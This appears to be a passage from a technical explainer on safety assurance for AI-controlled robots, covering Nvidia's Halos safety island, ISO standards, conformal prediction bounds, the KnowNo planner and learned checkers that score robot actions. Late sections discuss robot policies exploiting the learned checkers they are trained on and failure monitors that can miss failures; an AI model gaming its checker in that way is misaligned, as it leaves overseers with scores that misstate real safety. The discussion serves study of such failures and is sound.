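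Nvidia launched a product for this purpose in June 2026. *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* describes a robot computer with a "safety island", a small processor with its own power supply, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the part that runs the AI. The company calls the island "SIL 3 capable", which describes what engineers could build with it rather than the grade of a finished robot. One version of the software also runs AI programs and safety-critical functions in separate virtual machines. Like the seL4 kernel, this separation could protect a monitor's memory from an unverified controller.

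Another part of Halos uses cameras mounted in the building, which could show a robot the person round the corner whom its own cameras can't see. But software has to recognise the person in those images, so the protective function would again depend on learned perception.

These claims come from the vendor, Nvidia, which cites assessments by the testing companies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. But Nvidia releases its application note on using the system for safety only under a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can't easily check its safety argument. It also says that the robotics middleware in Halos isn't yet available for safety applications. Nvidia's description of the system contains no proof about how a robot behaves.

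Agility Robotics, the first user, is building the technology into the system that detects people near its humanoid, Digit. Agility's customers include Amazon and Toyota's Canadian factories, according to *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026). Nvidia also runs an inspection lab that prepares companies for certification by outside bodies.

Those bodies still lack some of the standards they would need, including one for industrial robots that balance actively. When the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) proposed a standard for these robots, it explained that the existing one for driverless trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories. ISO listed the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a working draft in June 2025. By June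 2026 it had become a committee draft, a stage at which experts can still change its requirements.

The technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) describes methods and risks for AI in protective functions. It distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using a conventional safety function to guard a machine that AI controls. Simplex and the barrier filters follow the second approach, although a filter that finds obstacles with a neural network also follows the first. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. The proposed scope of its second part, on guidance, covers both approaches. The third part, with worked examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

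This work on humanoids would not directly cover the errand, because ISO 25785-1 applies only to industrial sites. A household robot falls under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. ISO (2024) has drafted a revision, but a 2026 catalogue entry still lists it as unpublished. The current edition dates from 2014, long before anyone used a language model to control a robot.

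## Statistical guarantees and learned checkers

A safety module keeps the robot within a few simple rules, but it doesn't show whether the large model behind it chooses well. Engineers mostly get evidence about those choices from statistics or from a second model that rates them. The results establish much less than proofs do, though they can sound like proofs.

| Kind of result | Example for the errand | What it claims |
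|---|---|---|
| Proof | The robot never drives forward with an obstacle measured within 20 cm. | The rule holds in every case that the model covers. |
| Calibrated probability | In at least 95% of errands, every distance reading is within 12 cm of the truth. | Up to one errand in 20 may break the limit, and the figure applies only to errands like those in the data. |
| Score | A checker gives the next movement 0.93. | Nothing definite, until someone has compared such scores with outcomes. |

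A calibrated guarantee about the whole robot replaces the "for every" in the whole-chain claim with a probability:

$$\Pr_{(x_0,e)\sim D}\big(\tau(x_0,e)\models\varphi\big)\ \geq\ 1-\delta$$

Here *D* is the mix of situations the robot meets, and δ is the failure rate the engineers accept. They need examples drawn from *D*, but not a formula for *D* or for the camera.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose engineers run 99 errands and record the largest distance error in each. These 99 numbers are the calibration set. To get a limit that the next errand exceeds at most 5% of the time, the engineers sort the numbers and take the 95th smallest. In general, with *K* calibration errors, the limit *C* is the *p*-th smallest, where

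$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With *R*₀ for the new error, the guarantee is

$$\Pr(R_0 \leq C)\ \geq\ 1-\delta$$

If the new error comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This is true however the perception network works and whatever its size, but a poor network gets a large *C*.

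The errors must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new ones would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, also give the smallest useful calibration set:

$$K \geq \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 errands, and a 99.99% guarantee needs 9,999. With fewer, the formula returns an infinite limit.

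The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future errands, so an unlucky set can give a limit that covers less. With 100 calibration errors, the true coverage typically varies by about 2 percentage points, and with 1,000 by about 0.7. Engineers who want to be 99% sure of at least 95% coverage from their own set of 1,000 can use a correction that Lindemann and colleagues describe. Here, that means taking roughly the 98th percentile of the errors instead of the 95th.

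### A limit on perception error

A limit of this kind can serve as the error bound in a perception contract. If a proof shows that the controller is safe whenever the error stays below *C*, and the error stays below *C* throughout at least 95% of errands, then the robot is safe in at least 95% of errands.

Lindemann and colleagues simulate a robot that must come within 0.6 units of two places that it knows only from noisy sensors. For each calibration example, they record the larger of the two sensor errors, so that a single limit *C* covers both places. The planning program must bring the robot within 0.6 − *C* of each measured position. If the limit holds, each measured position is at most *C* from the real one, so the robot ends up within 0.6 units of both real places. In 500 repetitions for each number of calibration examples, the limit held in 96.3% of cases with 100 examples, 94.7%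 with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

As with the taxiing aircraft, an overall figure can hide poor results in dim light. Suppose one errand in ten takes place in dim light. A limit that holds in 99% of errands in good light and 59% of those in dim light holds in 95% of all errands. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the 95% separately for every possible input.

Engineers can calibrate separately for a few lighting conditions if they have enough data for each. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) use bounds that depend on the system's state. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) adapts the error measure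 to the context, because errors depend heavily on factors such as clutter and hidden objects.

### How the robot's own actions change the errors

A robot can break exchangeability by changing how it moves. Suppose it drove slowly during calibration, and the engineers found a small *C* and so let it drive faster and pass closer to people. At the higher speed the images blur and the errors grow, so the limit found at low speed no longer applies. Recalibrating at the new speed gives a larger *C*, which may make the controller slow down and change the errors again.

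The simplest fix is to stop changing the robot and calibrate with the exact software it will use. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) deals with the case where the recorded data come from a different controller. It divides the states into small regions, calibrates a limit for each, and widens every limit to allow for some change in the errors. The method assumes that small changes in the state cause only small changes in the errors. A camera can violate that assumption if a slight turn brings the sun into the lens.

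A theorem in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) limits how much such a shift can weaken the guarantee. The limit depends on the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. If that distance is 0.03, a 95% guarantee falls to 92% at worst. Moving the robot to a new starting point therefore weakens the guarantee little if its errors stay much the same.

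A guarantee of one failure in 10,000 is far more fragile. The same shift of 0.03 could raise the failure rate to about 3%, or 300 times the guaranteed rate. Establishing that the shift is no larger than 0.03 also requires data from the new conditions.

### A planner that asks for help

A robot can also use conformal prediction to decide when to ask a question. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced this for language-model planners with a system called KnowNo. The language model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

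These probabilities are often wrong, so KnowNo calibrates them on 400 example scenarios in which a person has marked the right option. The error for each example is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. The robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the conformal limit on this error.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and somebody asks for "a glass". The model gives 0.55 to the water glass, 0.3 to the wine glass and less than 0.1 to everything else. Two options are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If only one option had been above it, the robot would have acted without asking.

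Over several steps, the robot's choices affect what it sees next, which would break the condition. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one example and use the lowest probability the model gives a right option at any step. They build the calibration sequences by assuming that every earlier step was correct. This works because the robot stays on such a sequence as long as it keeps the right option and the person picks it. If the right option is ever missing, the task already counts as a failure, so what the robot sees afterwards doesn't affect the guarantee.

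| Test on a real robot | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| The same, never asking | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks with one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| The same, never asking | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The plans met their targets, but in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of tasks, well below 85%. The arm sometimes failed even when the plan was right. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a correct description of the objects, actions that succeed, and people who answer faithfully. For the errand, KnowNo could limit how often the robot chooses the wrong glass, but it could not limit how often the robot drops the glass after choosing correctly.

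The guarantee also holds with a bad language model, but the robot asks more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters regardless of what they stood for, the share of correct plans in the kitchen tasks stayed at 87%, but the robot would have asked in 86% of cases instead of 67%. These models are long outdated, and with a current one the robot would probably ask fewer questions for the same target. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner for use with conformal prediction. It also uses the worst error across all steps of a mission, and still assumes that missions in use come from the same distribution as the calibration missions.

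### How many trials a failure rate needs

Without calibration, engineers can run the robot and count failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For FEARL's 18 physical runs without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is about 15%. A robot that hit something in one run out of seven on average would still have about a 6% chance of completing 18 runs without a collision.

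| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at ten minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15% | 3 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 208 days |

One failure raises the last requirement from about 30,000 trials to about 47,000, and retraining the network to fix the fault means starting the trials again.

A perception error rate that sounds small per image can be large per hour. At 20 images a second, a camera takes 72,000 images an hour, so an error in 1 of every 10,000 images means about seven errors an hour. The danger depends on how the errors are spread. If each error lasts for one image, the robot is wrong for a twentieth of a second at a time, and the next image may correct it. If errors come in runs of 20 images, the same rate per image means the robot fails to see a person for a full second about once every three hours.

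A single robot cannot run long enough to demonstrate the low failure rates required for functional safety. Showing a rate below one failure in 10 million hours, the limit for SIL 3, would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or 3,400 years. The 82,000 humanoids projected to ship in 2026 could collect those hours in about 15 days, but they would all have to run the same software throughout, and the people around them would be exposed to the risk being measured.

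### Models that check other models

A learned checker is a trained model that rates a single plan, movement or run, whereas trials rate a whole robot. The checker can do this while the robot is working. Robotics papers usually call it a "verifier". *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) reviews about 150 verifiers and uses the word for anything that takes a situation and a candidate behaviour and returns a score, including formal proofs and a chatbot's rating of a video. It sorts the verifiers by where the judgment comes from.

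| Source of the judgment | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Two recordings, of which someone picks the better | It costs time, and people disagree. |
| A written rule or proof | A test of whether the glass ends up on the table | The position estimate is wrong, or the rule leaves something out. |
| A trained model | A vision-language model that judges a video | It accepts failures that a person would spot at once. |
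| The robot's own model | The policy's confidence in its own action | A familiar mistake gets a high score. |

Wan and colleagues find that verdicts that take less time and fewer resources usually provide less information about the task. Leading multimodal models, for example, have classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Papers often report a single figure for how well a checker agrees with people, without a confidence interval or the people's own error rate.

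### Keeping the best of several actions

Because most VLAs start from random noise when generating actions, a robot can sample several action chunks for the same image, score each with a checker and carry out the best. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with π0.5, sampling only two chunks at a time. They ran each simulated task 100 times, recorded whether the robot succeeded, and trained a small network to predict success from the current images, recent history and the next eight actions.

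The training data are crude because every action in a failed run counts as a failure, even a perfect grasp before the mistake. But the checker has fewer than a million parameters and adds only about 5% to the time per decision. GPT-6 Astra in the same role took 7.4 seconds per decision and did no better, though the small checker had the advantage of being trained separately for each task.

Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, tested the idea one level higher, on steps such as "pick up the apple". Using an off-the-shelf model as the checker brought no improvement, apparently because general knowledge of language was not enough. They therefore had OpenAI's o3 insert plausible mistakes into successful runs, such as fetching an apple instead of a banana, and explain each one. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these examples.

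| Checker | Test | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | Four simulated tabletop tasks | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Three tasks on a real arm | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| Singhi and colleagues | LangR, simulated household tasks | 65% | 71% |
| Singhi and colleagues | EB-ALFRED, simulated household tasks | 44% | 49% |

The gain on the real arm is the most convincing. With 150 runs per method, chance would produce such a difference about once in 8,000 experiments. Most of the evidence comes from placing a soft toy on a plate, where success rose from 64% to 94%. Success on the drawer task rose from 38% to 52%, which could easily be chance with 50 runs per method. The gain in simulation is also uncertain, because a gap of at least 3.5 points would arise by chance about one time in eight if the 600 runs per method were independent.

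Singhi and colleagues assume that the robot can carry out any step the software chooses, so their figures leave out execution failures such as dropped objects. A checker can also look for actions that don't match the instruction, the mismatch between plan and action that some VLAs show. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, rephrase the instruction in several ways, sample actions for each version and keep the action that fits best. They report gains of 22% on familiar simulated tasks and 13% on unfamiliar ones, compared with using the same data to train the policy further. On a real robot, they report an improvement of 45 percentage points.

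### Why better success rates are not a guarantee

Even with the checker, the real arm failed in 49 of 150 runs. A higher success rate also doesn't imply fewer dangerous failures. Wan and colleagues report that, on all the benchmarks that measure safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

Choosing the best candidate requires only a ranking, not calibrated scores, so *Looking Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains its checker only to rank. The checker compares each candidate with the robot's recent movements and raises success by 6 to 18 percentage points. But one candidate always ranks first, even if all five would spill the water.

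Adding candidates reduces risk less than it would if their errors were independent, because one network generates them all from the same image. If that network misses a person's hand, all five candidates may pass through the hand. If the candidates were independent and each had a 10% chance of being dangerous, all five would be dangerous only once in 100,000 decisions.

Sampling more candidates can even increase the risk, because the robot picks the one the checker rates highest, and that rating may be a mistake. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is dangerous and the checker wrongly gives it the top score. A robot that samples one candidate per decision would carry out a dangerous action in 0.1% of decisions, while one that picks the top-rated of 100 would do so in 9.5%. Hsieh and colleagues used two candidates and left open what happens with more.

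Training a policy on a checker's scores is a much more intensive search of the same kind. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) does a limited form of this. A vision-language model draws a path for the gripper on the first image, the robot keeps whichever of five candidate movements stays closest to the path, and the policy then learns from the successful runs. This raised success in simulation by 10% on average, without new human demonstrations. But the path stays fixed for the whole run, so if someone later puts a hand in the way, the checker still gives the highest score to the movement that follows the path.

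According to Wan and colleagues, robotics researchers have barely measured how far a policy can exploit a learned checker before the checker's scores stop reflecting the task. They propose scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of checkers not used in training. If the policy's score rises by 20 points on the training checker but by 5 on the panel, only a quarter of the gain appears in the panel's scores. This comparison would expose many false improvements, though the panel may miss some of the same errors as the training checker.

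### Whether calibration can turn a checker into a guarantee

Calibration can give a checker a real guarantee, but engineers need to examine what it covers. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that chooses among sampled actions. The software predicts each action's outcome, describes it in words, and then keeps a set of actions that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. As with KnowNo, this limits how often the choice is wrong under conditions like those in the calibration set.

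Calibrated failure detectors often limit false alarms but not missed failures, which matter more. Wan and colleagues describe SAFE, which monitors a VLA's internal activity and raises an alarm when a run seems to be failing. Its calibration limits how often it interrupts a run that would have succeeded, but not how often it misses a failure, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee.

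To limit missed failures, engineers would have to calibrate the detector on failed runs. By the formula above, guaranteeing that it detects 95% of failures of a given kind takes at least 19 examples of that kind. Engineers could collect that many dropped glasses in an afternoon, but they would have to stage collisions with people using dummies and then show that the detector reacts to a dummy as it would to a person.

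The examples also have to match the way the robot uses the checker. If the robot keeps the highest-scoring of five actions, engineers must calibrate on actions chosen this way, because their scores are the most likely to be too high. Someone also has to judge each outcome correctly, and using a second learned checker for this would carry its mistakes into the guarantee.

Retraining breaks the condition again, because the new policy produces different actions and may have learned to produce actions that the checker overrates. Wan and colleagues note that continuous recalibration gives guarantees only in the long run, not after a fixed number of errands. If a manufacturer updates its household robot every month and wants a conformal guarantee of at most one failure in 10,000 errands, it would therefore need at least 9,999 new calibration errands each month.
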